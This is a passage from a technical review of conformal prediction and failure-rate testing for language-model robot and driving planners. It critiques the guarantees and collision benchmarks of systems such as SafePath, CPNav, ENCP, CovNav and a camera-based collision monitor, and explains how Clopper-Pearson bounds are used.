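P(chosen path is safe) ≥ 1 − α − P(the set contains a safe path, but the rule picks an unsafe one).

Doula and colleagues' results show that the last term matters. They compared five ways of choosing the final path, all with δ = 0.85 and no handovers, so whenever a set contained several paths, SafePath had accepted them as equivalent.

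| Rule for choosing the final path | Collisions at α = 0.3 (%) | Collisions at α = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average of all paths | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Average weighted by confidence | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Fewest predicted collisions | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The paths in a set are not equally safe. Picking one at random led to about twice as many collisions as picking the one with the fewest predicted collisions when α = 0.3, and almost three times as many when α = 0.5.

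The path with the highest confidence did worse than a random one at both levels. The difference is only a handful of frames, but it counts against a method that filters paths by this confidence. Even if its coverage holds, a filter with uninformative scores is no more likely to remove dangerous paths than safe ones.

### Premises that would repair the proof

The most direct repair is to measure similarity in metres. Let c(p) be the smallest gap between the car and any other road user along path p. If no point of the car's body is ever more than d metres apart on paths p and p′ at the same moment, then

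c(p′) ≥ c(p) − d.

So if the set contains a path with a gap of at least d, and every other path stays within d of it, no path in the set leads to a collision. This premise requires stricter calibration, which may count a path as correct only if its gap is at least d. It would also exclude many of SafePath's sets. In the cyclist example, the paths for slowing down and overtaking end 6 and 9 metres ahead, so treating them as equivalent would require a gap of at least 3 metres.

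Another repair is to calibrate for a different event, that every member of the set is safe. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold so that this event has probability at least 1 − α. The member chosen from the set is then safe with at least that probability, whatever rule is used to choose it.

For SafePath, the score of a calibration scene would be the highest confidence the second model gave to any unsafe candidate, or zero if all were safe. The threshold t is again the k-th smallest score, and the set keeps only options with a confidence above t. An unsafe path gets in only if the new scene's score exceeds t, which happens with probability at most α. This guarantee leads to more empty sets, and a human has to decide whenever the set is empty. If the path with the highest confidence is often unsafe, t is high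 and most sets are empty.

On nuScenes, however, this filter would pass every path at α = 0.1, because more than 90% of the scores would be zero. Random choices from the sets collided in well under 1% of cases and a set has at most five members, so only a few per cent of the sets can have contained a colliding path. An error level of 10% is therefore too loose to be of interest in this test.

A planner can also put outcomes in the set instead of actions. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) start from a set that contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, and prove that a cautious agent should choose the action with the best worst case over that set. For the car, the set might contain two outcomes, one where the cyclist goes straight on and one where the cyclist swerves left. A path that is safe in both cases is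 safe whenever the set contains what the cyclist does. A set of paths does not support this argument, because the planner knows only that some path in the set is good, not which one.

The last option is to calibrate the path the planner finally chooses. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, treat the whole planner as a black box, including its rule for choosing a path. For each recorded drive, the score is the clearance the planner predicted for its chosen path minus the clearance that path would really have had. They use the k-th smallest score as a correction q and subtract it from every later prediction. If q is 1.43 metres, a predicted clearance of 2 metres becomes a certified clearance of 0.57 metres, while a prediction of 1 metre yields no certificate.

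They tested this on 300 drives from nuPlan, another public driving dataset, using half for calibration and half for testing. The planner was PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules. At a 10% error level, with one predicted future per scene, q was 1.43 metres and 68.7% of the chosen paths got a certificate. When they averaged over the worst of many predicted futures, q fell to 0.03 metres and the share rose to 87.3%. The true clearance was at least as large as the certified clearance in 93.3 to 96.7% of the test drives.

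This bound limits the probability that a path is both certified and too close to something, so up to 0.10/0.687, or about 15%, of the certified paths in the first version could be unsafe without violating it. In the test, a path was both certified and too close in less than 1% of drives for that version and in at most 2% for the others. Chang and Ahmed calibrated single plans, so they also make no claim about a car that keeps replanning. Their proof doesn't depend on the planner, though, so a developer could run all three of SafePath's stages on each calibration scene and certify the final path in the same way. Chang and Ahmed cite SafePath only in passing, among methods that calibrate predictions of other road users' motion, and don't discuss its proof.

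### What the collision rates measure

SafePath's main result on nuScenes is an average collision rate of 0.13%, which is 70% lower than GPT-Driver's 0.44%. DriveVLM, a planner built on a vision-language model, has 0.27% in the same comparison, and UniAD, a planner that learns to drive from camera images, has 0.31%.

We can learn little about the theorem from these rates. According to the appendix, the 0.13% collision rate is for α = 0.5, where the theorem guarantees a safe path in only 50% of scenes. At α = 0.3, where the guarantee is 70%, the rate is 0.20%. The collision rate is therefore lower with the weaker guarantee, and both rates are less than a hundredth of the failure rates the theorem allows. If the test frames were independent, counting the collisions would give a far tighter bound than the certificate does.

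The paper is inconsistent about which setting produced which collision rates. Its main text reports an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. In this test, the full system has a collision rate of 0.13% at α = 0.3, and the version without conformal prediction has a rate of 0.20%. Doula and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction reduces collisions by 35%. But the rates for the version without it, 0.08%, 0.18% and 0.34% at one, two and three seconds, are identical to the appendix's rates for the full system at α = 0.3. If the appendix is right, the 35% reduction comes from comparing two values of α, and the paper contains no test of the method with and without conformal prediction.

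A further doubt concerns the comparison with GPT-Driver. Researchers score nuScenes collisions by two different rules. The rule from UniAD takes the rates at exactly one, two and three seconds. The rule from ST-P3, another camera-based planner, averages over all waypoints up to each of those times, which dilutes late collisions. *ActiveAD* (2024) adds that UniAD's rule counts only collisions with vehicles, while the other includes pedestrians. *GPT-Driver* reports both:

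| Planner and scoring rule | 1 s (%) | 2 s (%) | 3 s (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Driver, UniAD rule | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| GPT-Driver, ST-P3 rule | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| SafePath, rule not stated | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The reduction is 70% if SafePath's figures follow the UniAD rule and 24% if they follow the ST-P3 rule. A more recent planner, *WAM-Diff* (2025), reaches 0.28% under the UniAD rule and 0.11% under the ST-P3 rule, so SafePath would be far ahead of it under the first and slightly behind under the second. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds GPT-Driver's method with open models, avoids this confusion for distances from the recorded path by reporting both ways of averaging them.

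These percentages represent very few collisions. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that a difference of 0.05 percentage points is only two or three of 4,819 samples. SafePath's 0.13% is about six collisions, and GPT-Driver's rate is about 21 by one rule and eight by the other. Zhai and colleagues also found that about 2% of the recorded human paths count as collisions on the usual half-metre grid, although the recording car never hit anything. A planner can evidently do well in this test without any information about other road users, since a small network they trained only on the car's own motion and a turn command had a collision rate of 0.19% by the ST-P3 rule.

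A path can also pass the test without being safe in the ordinary sense. SafePath's definition of a safe path requires safety margins as well as no collisions, but the collision rate doesn't measure those margins. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), between 7 and 8% of the plans of four well-known planners came within one metre of a road user. The collision rate doesn't count leaving the road, either. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that 1.92% of the plans of one such planner, VAD, crossed the edge of the drivable area.

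### When the plan changes the traffic

All the nuScenes results are open-loop, meaning that the planner proposes a path and the software compares it with a recording, but nobody drives it. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, shows that such tests can reveal little about how well a planner drives. UniAD's planner collides in 0.28% of open-loop tests, but it crashed in two thirds of the scenarios in HUGSIM, a realistic simulator in which its decisions affected what happened next. Those scenarios range from easy ones with no added cars to extreme ones in which most of the added cars steer at the planner's own. Look also found that the choice of collision rule can reverse a ranking. Under a strict rule, a simple textbook planner had a collision rate of 0.14%, compared with 0.53% for UniAD's planner. Under UniAD's own rule, the rates were 0.75% for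 the textbook planner and 0.28% for UniAD's.

Doula and colleagues did run a closed-loop test, in a much simpler simulator with highways, intersections and roundabouts. SafePath had a success rate of 98%, compared with 73% for GPT-Driver, and the average time to a collision was 100 frames for SafePath and 85 for GPT-Driver. The test consisted of ten sequences of 100 frames, so a success rate per sequence would be a multiple of 10%. The reported rates must therefore count something smaller, such as single decisions. Decisions within a sequence depend on each other, so there are at most ten independent cases, and even ten perfect runs would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. The gap between the two planners is encouraging, but the test can't confirm a bound, and the theorem only concerns a single three-second plan.

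Doula and colleagues call real-world tests a critical next step and suggest starting on test tracks or in virtual reality. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on exchangeable, representative calibration data, and they propose scores that adapt to unfamiliar scenes. They also doubt whether two language models in sequence can answer fast enough for a moving car. *GPT-Driver* did not answer this question even for one model, because OpenAI's interface did not reveal how long the model took to compute a path.

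## Navigation and driving from camera images

SafePath receives a list of road users and their positions, so other software has already interpreted the scene. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can score possible moves directly from a camera image. If it mistakes a mirror for a doorway, that mistake affects the score, so calibration has to account for errors of perception as well as reasoning.

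Images also make it harder to say what counts as one case, because successive pictures from one journey show nearly the same scene. The robot's choices also determine what its camera shows next, which creates a problem that *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls closed-loop distribution shift. As with the safety filters that Tabbara and colleagues studied, installing the calibrated component changes the robot's behaviour. With a corrected obstacle detector, the robot takes different routes and sees the furniture from angles missing from the calibration pictures.

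Four systems from autumn 2026 apply conformal prediction to camera images. Three search or navigate buildings, and the fourth checks driving plans.

### Searching for an object

In *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot searches an unfamiliar home for an object, such as a chair, without a map. From an image with depth information, a geometric program lists collision-free straight moves of 0.75 to 1.7 metres and adds the option of turning around. One query to GPT-5 Nano then returns whether the object is in view and a score from 0 to 1 for how promising the view is. Another returns a score for each move. The confidence in a move is its score multiplied by the score of the view.

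CPNav uses sequence-level calibration, but a search program identifies the correct actions instead of a person. In each of 500 simulated journeys, the program compares paths that reach the object and looks for the one whose lowest-confidence move has the highest confidence. The journey's nonconformity score is one minus the confidence in that move. For a 70% coverage target with 99% confidence, Chen and colleagues tighten α from 0.30 to 0.25 and get a threshold of 0.94, so the prediction set keeps every move with a confidence of at least 0.06. The covered event is that every move on the best path stays in the set.

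In KnowNo, a person picks the correct option from the set. CPNav instead takes the move with the highest confidence. That move may lead away from the path, but this robot, unlike a car in traffic, can go back. It stores every position it has visited and the moves it has not yet tried there. Chen and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the object with probability at least 70% if a path exists among the listed moves, the robot executes moves reliably, and it has enough steps to try every move that passed the threshold.

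The requirement that a path exists is stricter than it looks, because the program drops moves that end mostly in explored areas, and an early detour can make it drop a move that the path needs. The proof also requires that the model never mistake another object for the goal, since the robot stops when the model reports the goal in view. Chen and colleagues do not list this condition.

In 200 simulated journeys on HM3D, a collection of scanned homes, CPNav succeeded in 86.0%, compared with 81.0% for a robot that always followed the highest raw score. On another collection, MP3D, the rates were 77.0% and 68.5%. These results are poor evidence for the bound, because the uncalibrated robot also exceeded 70% on HM3D. The paper does not report how often the set retained the whole path.

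Unless the set is empty, it includes the move with the highest confidence, so calibration changes the robot's choice only when no untried move reaches the threshold of 0.06. The robot then turns back, which probably explains why CPNav travelled 29.2 metres on average instead of 35.4, and why its advantage was larger when each journey was limited to 50 steps (73.0% against 60.3%). A cutoff chosen by hand might work just as well, but none of the competing methods used one.

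The theorem bounds how often searches fail, but it does not cover collisions, which the robot avoids by using the depth image and keeping a 5-centimetre margin around itself. In two real apartments, CPNav, with a target of only 55%, succeeded in 20 of 24 journeys, while the uncalibrated robot succeeded in 16. Chen and colleagues calibrated this version in simulation, so its guarantee assumes that the apartments are exchangeable with simulated homes.

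### Following spoken-style directions

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies agents that follow written directions through a building. Its main benchmark is Room-to-Room, which *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced with 21,567 instructions in 90 scanned buildings. At each step the agent receives a panorama and either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. The planners are four networks trained for this task, not general-purpose language models.

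ENCP adjusts the usual nonconformity score to the network's confidence at each step. If p(a) is the confidence in move a and p_max is the highest confidence in any move, the score is

(1 − p(a)) / (2 − p_max).

With a threshold of 0.6, a move therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.34 when p_max is 0.9, but only 0.04 when p_max is 0.4. The set grows at steps where no move has a clearly higher confidence than the others. Each calibration journey contributes its worst step. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the correct move at every step of a new journey.

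Feliren and colleagues compare this with treating every step as a separate calibration case. For DUET, one of the four networks, with a 90% target, calibrating on separate steps produced sets that averaged 2.6 moves and contained the correct move 85.4% of the time. ENCP's sets averaged 6.7 moves and contained it 96.5% of the time. ENCP's coverage is higher mainly because its 90% target applies to whole journeys, which is stricter than applying it to each step.

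A covered journey can still fail, because the agent follows its top-ranked move even when the set contains others. DUET completed 71.2% of journeys without help. When the simulator supplied the correct move at every step where the set had more than eight moves, success rose to 91.1% with a help rate of 32.3%. Supplying the correct move whenever the set had more than one move raised success to 98.8% and the help rate to 68.7%.

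Feliren and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover these assisted journeys, because help changes what the agent sees next. KnowNo avoids this problem because its calibration missions follow correct actions.

### New buildings

When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test journeys at random from the same pool, average coverage of whole journeys was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they instead calibrated in buildings from the networks' training data and tested in new buildings, coverage missed the target in five of six combinations of network and benchmark.

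Exchangeability holds for a journey in a new building if every journey takes place in a different building and all the buildings are drawn independently from one source. If a few buildings supply many calibration journeys each, those journeys are a weak basis for predictions about a new building. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes the same problem in predicting test scores in a new classroom from those of pupils in a handful of other classrooms.

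Suppose one building in ten is so dark that every journey there gets a worse score than any journey elsewhere. Developers collect 200 journeys from each of five buildings and choose a 95% target. The probability that none of the five is dark is 0.9^5, or 59%. In that case, the threshold excludes correct moves in all dark buildings, so coverage in new buildings cannot exceed 90%. Averaged over every possible choice of five buildings, coverage is about 90.5%, so even the marginal guarantee fails. Collecting 2,000 journeys from each of the five would not help.

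Lee and colleagues fix the method by giving each building the same total weight. With K calibration buildings, each gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its journeys. The remaining 1/(K + 1) represents the new building and goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α. The guarantee then holds for a journey in a new building if the buildings are exchangeable and the journeys within each building are also exchangeable.

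With K buildings, the smallest error that this method can certify is 1/(K + 1), regardless of the number of journeys. That is about 17% for five buildings. According to the *VLN-CE Dataset* page, the version of Room-to-Room with continuous movement has validation journeys in 53 buildings from the training data and 11 new ones. The limits are 1.9% for the 53 buildings and 8.3% for the 11 new ones.

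The 53 familiar buildings are still the wrong ones to calibrate on. The networks have trained in them and probably do better there, so these buildings are not exchangeable with new ones under any weighting. A developer who wants a guarantee for new buildings has to use the 11 unfamiliar ones or scan more. The developer could also collect a few labelled journeys in the new building itself, a case that *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers.

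The same issue affects CPNav. Chen and colleagues draw a random scene for each of their 500 calibration journeys and compute the 99% confidence as if all 500 were independent. That is reasonable for new journeys in the same collection of homes, but the number of different homes in the calibration set limits what they can claim about a new home.

### Deciding when to reason for longer

*CovNav* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to save computing time. Its robot also searches a home for an object, such as a bed. When it detects a landmark, such as a sofa, it checks whether beds are usually found nearby. For pairs drawn from 80 common object types, it looks up the answer in a table that GPT-5 filled in beforehand. For other pairs, it asks a yes-or-no question of Qwen3-8B, a small open model running on the robot's own computer.

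If the prediction set contains exactly one answer, the robot uses the model's confidence in "yes" to rate the area around the landmark. If the set is empty or contains both answers, the same model reasons step by step and answers again.

Each calibration example is one question about two objects, which is less than a step. Wu and colleagues generated 1,200 questions about typical objects from four types of room. The correct answer is "yes" if both objects belong to the same type of room and "no" if they don't. They set α to 0.5, which guarantees only a 50% probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer. Choosing "yes" or "no" at random would achieve the same probability. Even this guarantee is doubtful in use, because the calibration questions are about typical objects, whereas the model answers only questions that the table of common objects doesn't settle.

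With two possible answers, the conformal rule amounts to a cutoff on confidence. Let m be the higher of the two confidences and t the lowest confidence that passes the threshold. If t is above ½, the prediction set contains one answer when m ≥ t and is empty otherwise. If t is ½ or less, the set contains one answer when m > 1 − t and both otherwise. In both cases the model reasons for longer when m is too low, and calibration only sets the cutoff.

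In KnowNo, a stricter guarantee leads to more requests for help. However, weakening the guarantee in CovNav by raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the share of questions that trigger slow reasoning from 8.2% to 22.4%. This happens because a larger α raises t, and raising t above ½ makes more sets empty.

The rule saves time with little loss of success. On 100 journeys from HM3D, the robot succeeded in 51.5% with fast answers only and 64.2% with slow reasoning for every question. CovNav used slow reasoning for 12.4% of questions and succeeded in 62.8%, taking 0.72 seconds on average instead of 3.40. Choosing questions at random, with slow reasoning for about half of them, gave 57.1%, so it matters which questions get the extra time. The evidence for calibration itself is weaker, because the best of three hand-picked cutoffs reached 60.9%, about two journeys fewer than CovNav.

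Even a bound on the answers would guarantee little about whole journeys. Wu and colleagues attribute only 19 to 21% of failed journeys to wrong inferences. They attribute 45 to 52% to perception errors, such as overlooking the bed or mistaking something else for it, and most of the rest to the robot getting stuck.

### Raising the alarm before a collision

*VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews driving systems and finds that none of the usual ways of building a vision-language model into a car includes a safety guarantee. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the planner unchanged and adds a monitor that checks each planned trajectory.

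The monitor draws the trajectory onto the front camera image and asks a vision-language model whether it is safe. The models' answers missed most of the trajectories that led to a collision. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 4.6% of them and Cosmos-Reason2-8B recognised 39.1%, so a small classifier instead estimates the probability of a collision from the model's internal state just before it answers.

Calibration uses separate thresholds for "safe" and "unsafe", and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the prediction set contains "unsafe". With one shared threshold, the many safe frames could account for most of the coverage while the monitor missed collisions. Calibration also adjusts the unsafe threshold for each image by giving more weight to calibration frames that resemble it, then corrects the result with a second calibration sample. The guarantee is still an average over images, because exact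 coverage for each image is impossible without further assumptions.

The target is a 90% probability that the monitor raises an alarm when following the trajectory for the next 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. Each calibration example is a single frame. The data are 40,455 frames from 30 simulated scenarios involving sudden braking, pedestrians on the road or a wall. Marques and colleagues kept all frames from a scenario on the same side of the split, so the test scenarios were new.

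| Version of the monitor | Collisions flagged, Qwen / Cosmos (%) | False alarms on safe frames, Qwen / Cosmos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 89.6 / 88.4 | 51.8 / 44.5 |
| Same threshold for every image | 77.5 / 80.5 | 27.7 / 30.4 |
| Similarity measured without simplifying the image data | 84.3 / 82.4 | 41.6 / 37.9 |
| One threshold shared by both labels | 70.9 / 66.7 | 15.4 / 11.9 |

The full version comes close to its target, but the proof does not explain why. If the frames were exchangeable, the versions in the second and third rows would have the same 90% guarantee, but they miss that target by 6 to 12 percentage points. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that frames from one drive are correlated and that the new scenarios differ from the calibration scenarios. They also find that the results are sensitive to the settings of the similarity measure, so the full version might miss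 the target in other scenarios.

A monitor that raised the alarm at random in 90% of frames would also flag 90% of collisions, so false alarms matter as much as coverage. With Qwen, only about one alarm in four was correct, even though 16% of the test frames led to a collision. If one frame in a thousand led to a collision, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be correct.

The probability that a trajectory leads to a collision that the monitor misses is at most α times the probability that it leads to a collision. This bound applies to single frames and does not carry over to whole journeys. A car checks its plan many times on the way to a wall. If the misses are scattered, another frame will probably trigger the alarm, but if they all occur at the same tenth of walls, the car will hit those walls without warning. An alarm also helps only if the car has a safe alternative, and braking at every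 alarm would lead the car into situations that the calibration frames did not include.

### From covered events to safe journeys

The table gives the event each system's guarantee covers and the system's main result. ENCP's coverage refers to whole journeys, and its success rates are for DUET.

| System | Event covered | Calibration unit | Target (%) | Achieved coverage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
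| CPNav | Every move on the best path is in the set | Journey | 70 | Not reported | Success on HM3D rises from 81.0% to 86.0% |
| ENCP | The correct move is in the set at every step | Journey | 90 | On target in the same buildings, mostly below it in new ones | Success rises from 71.2% to 91.1% with a 32.3% help rate |
| CovNav | The correct yes-or-no answer is in the set | Question | 50 | Not reported | Success on HM3D rises from 51.5% to 62.8% with slow reasoning for 12.4% of questions |
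| Driving monitor | A trajectory that leads to a collision triggers an alarm | Frame | 90 | 89.6% (Qwen), 88.4% (Cosmos) | False alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of safe frames |

None of these bounds limits the share of journeys that end in a collision. Dixit and colleagues obtained such a bound in 2024 for a four-legged robot crossing rooms full of chairs. They calibrated on 400 simulated rooms and gave each room a single score, which is how far the software must enlarge the detector's boxes to enclose every chair from every position the robot might occupy. In practice, they checked a fixed sample of positions. Because the score does not depend on the route, the robot can change its route without invalidating the calibration.

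If the enlarged boxes enclose all the chairs, a robot that stays outside the boxes cannot hit a chair. The probability of a collision in a new room is then at most 15%, provided that nothing in the room moves, the robot knows its own position, and the planner keeps it out of the boxes. The boxes had to be enlarged by 73 centimetres on each side. Calibrating on the average position instead of the worst one gave an enlargement of only 2 centimetres. In 30 real room layouts, the robot with the larger boxes avoided collisions in 90% of trials, while the robot with the smaller ones hit a chair in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the 85% target, but the difference between the two robots is large.

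A developer could combine this bound with CPNav's. If the search fails in at most 30% of homes and the detector in at most 15%, the robot finds the object without a collision in at least 55%. But the larger boxes would block some of CPNav's moves, so the developer would have to recalibrate the search with the boxes in place.

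## Bounding the failure rate by repeated testing

A developer can also run the finished system in new scenarios and count its failures, without considering how the planner works. If the scenarios are independent draws from the scenario distribution, the count gives an upper bound on the system's failure rate. A failure can be any event that a person or a program can recognise by the end of a run, such as a dropped bowl, a scraped chair or a wrong answer from the human helper. The bound applies to the path the robot takes, so it doesn't depend on the step from a good set of options to a good choice, where SafePath's proof fails.

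### From a count to a bound

Suppose the planner fails in x of n runs. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published an exact way to turn such a count into a bound. At 95% confidence, the upper bound u is the failure rate at which x failures or fewer would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · u^k · (1 − u)^(n − k) = 0.05.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. If the true failure rate is above u, the test had less than a 5% chance of producing this few failures. So whatever the true rate is, at most 5% of tests give a bound that is too low.

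With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − u)^n = 0.05, which gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Ten runs without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Showing that a planner fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure, or 4.7 million if one fails.

| Runs | Bound with no failures (%) | Bound with 1 failure (%) | Bound with 5 failures (%) |
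|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 | 39.4 | 77.8 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 1.05 |

A two-sided interval splits the 5% between a lower and an upper bound, so each bound is slightly looser than a one-sided bound would be. For example, 37 successes in 50 runs give an interval of roughly 60% to 85% for the success rate.

The team testing a planner has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose it keeps testing the same planner until it sees 300 successful runs in a row, then reports a failure rate below 1%. A planner that fails in 2% of scenarios will reach such a streak after about 21,000 runs on average, which may take only a few days in a simulator. If the team repairs the planner after a failure, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different planner.

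### The link to conformal prediction

Tabbara and colleagues use this kind of test to certify their driving controller after calibrating its safety filter. They show that k failures in N independent runs correspond to the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1) for the probability of a safe run. The 5% quantile of this distribution is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the success rate. With no failures, it gives the same formula as the smallest error level that N calibration cases can certify. Conformal prediction uses the same statistics, but there the developer chooses an error level and adjusts a threshold to meet it, whereas in testing the developer finds out what error level a fixed planner meets.

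The derivation has a flaw, but the bound is still valid. The proof applies conformal prediction with α = (k + 1)/(N + 1), but conformal prediction requires α to be chosen before the test, and k is known only afterward. A planner that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. By the proof, the probability of a safe run would then be at least 10/11, about 91%, when it is really 90%. The 5% quantile, 74%, holds as a bound because Clopper and Pearson's argument doesn't involve α.

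The highway experiment shows why the whole system needs testing even after calibration. A simulated car had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding another, and with its ordinary controller it crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Tabbara and colleagues trained five safety filters, which reduced this to between 2% and 22%. The filter with the largest conformal correction, and therefore the most cautious threshold, did worst, which only complete runs could reveal. The researchers attribute this to the filter switching to its cautious controller too early, in situations that were rare in that controller's training.

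The best of the five filters failed once in 50 runs, which on its own gives a bound of 9.1%. But anyone who picks that filter after seeing the results is partly selecting for luck. For all five bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 99% confidence, which raises the best filter's bound to almost 13%.

### Frames, drives and scenes

Frames from one drive resemble each other, so they are not independent trials. If each drive supplies m frames, and the outcomes of two frames from the same drive have correlation ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

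n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 drives of 100 frames each and ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 frames are worth about 40. If none of the frames shows a failure, nobody can estimate ρ, and the safe choice is to count 20 drives.

Even separate runs can be too similar to count as independent. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt real streets in a simulator and had a pedestrian step out from behind a parked vehicle. One planner, LAW, hit no pedestrian in 163 runs. If the runs were independent, its collision rate would be at most 1.8%. But they took place in only 19 street scenes, and counting each scene once gives a bound of about 15%. LAW was also a poor planner, covering 4% of the route on average and never getting past the place where the pedestrian crossed. A car that barely moves can pass any test that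 counts only collisions, as can a planner that always asks for help.

Luo and colleagues measure uncertainty in their main results by resampling whole scenes. They draw 20 scenes at random from the 20 in the test set, allowing repeats, recompute the result, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these results forms the interval. For another planner, ReCogDrive, further training raised the share of collision-free plans from 39.0% to 76.5% (95% interval 72.4% to 80.5%).

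*Language2Drive*, a benchmark by You, Fan and colleagues (2026), treats dependence the same way. It gives a planner two different instructions in the same scene, such as turning left and going straight at one junction, and counts the pair as a success only if the planner obeys both. Otherwise a car that always turned left would pass half the tests. One part of the benchmark has 38 pairs from 19 recordings, with four wordings of each instruction, which makes 304 queries per model. But *Language2Drive* resamples the 19 recordings and doesn't count rewordings or retries as new scenes.

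Resampling cannot usefully bound the rate of an event that never occurs in the data, because every new sample also contains no occurrences and the interval has zero width. On those 19 recordings, none of the five models ever obeyed both instructions of a pair. Resampling would put the success rate at exactly zero, while the zero-failure rule, applied to successes, gives an upper bound of 15%. The same problem arises for a planner with no recorded collisions, so a developer who wants to bound its failure rate should use Clopper-Pearson with each scene as one trial.

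Testing each kind of scene separately can expose a planner with a "narrow bridge" problem. Luo and colleagues divide the hidden-pedestrian cases into four groups of 50 by the time to collision when the pedestrian comes into view, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.0 seconds. If a planner passed every case and the cases were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 8.4% in each group, with 95% confidence that all four bounds hold. Pooling the 200 cases would give a single bound of 1.5%, but it would hold only for that mix of cases.

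### Failures too rare to wait for

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure rule to road deaths. American traffic causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years to record that many, and it would take longer if the cars were safer.

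Paddock told Automotive Fleet, in *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*, that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. With no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would still be about 27 times the human rate. Less serious events take far fewer miles to bound. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to bound the injury rate at that level. These figures assume that the software stays the same throughout, which is unlikely over 12.5 years.

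Once cars are in service, their ordinary trips provide the test miles. Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the distance driven, but Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, point out that public crash reports in the United States omit the distance.

Simulation is quicker, and it lets developers concentrate on dangerous situations. A situation that occurs on a share w of trips and has a failure rate p contributes w × p to the overall failure rate. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle on one trip in 10,000, and the planner handles 3,000 independent simulated cases without a collision. The bound on p is then 0.1%, so this situation causes a collision on at most one trip in 10 million. Testing the same claim without simulation would take about 30 million ordinary trips.

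This shortcut needs a reliable value for w, and it covers only the situations the developer has thought of. The remaining trips make up nearly all of the total, so bounding their failure rate at one in 10 million would still take about 30 million runs without a failure, unless the developer has some other reason to believe those trips are safe.

Results from a simulator also may not carry over to the road. Luo and colleagues tested three versions of ReCogDrive in a real van, with a dummy pulled across its path. In the simulator, the three versions passed the pedestrian safely in 15%, 43% and 86% of runs. In the van, they succeeded in one, four and two of five runs, so the best version in the simulator came second on the track. Five runs per version are too few to confirm or refute the simulator's ranking. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 28% to 99.5% for four successes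 in five runs, and 5% to 85% for two.

Another way to save runs is to test only the part of the system that nobody can model. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) assumes that the robot's motion is known and only its perception is uncertain. It computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for how often the perception network gives each possible reading in each true state, and divides the permitted error probability among the intervals so that they all hold at once. With 20 intervals and 95% confidence overall, the one-sided upper bound on an error rate after n samples with no errors rises from about 3/n to about 6/n. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts such intervals into a model of the whole system and computes the highest failure probability that the intervals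 allow. Both methods can bound the probability of failures that never occurred in testing, but only if the rest of the model is right.

### Many answers to one prompt

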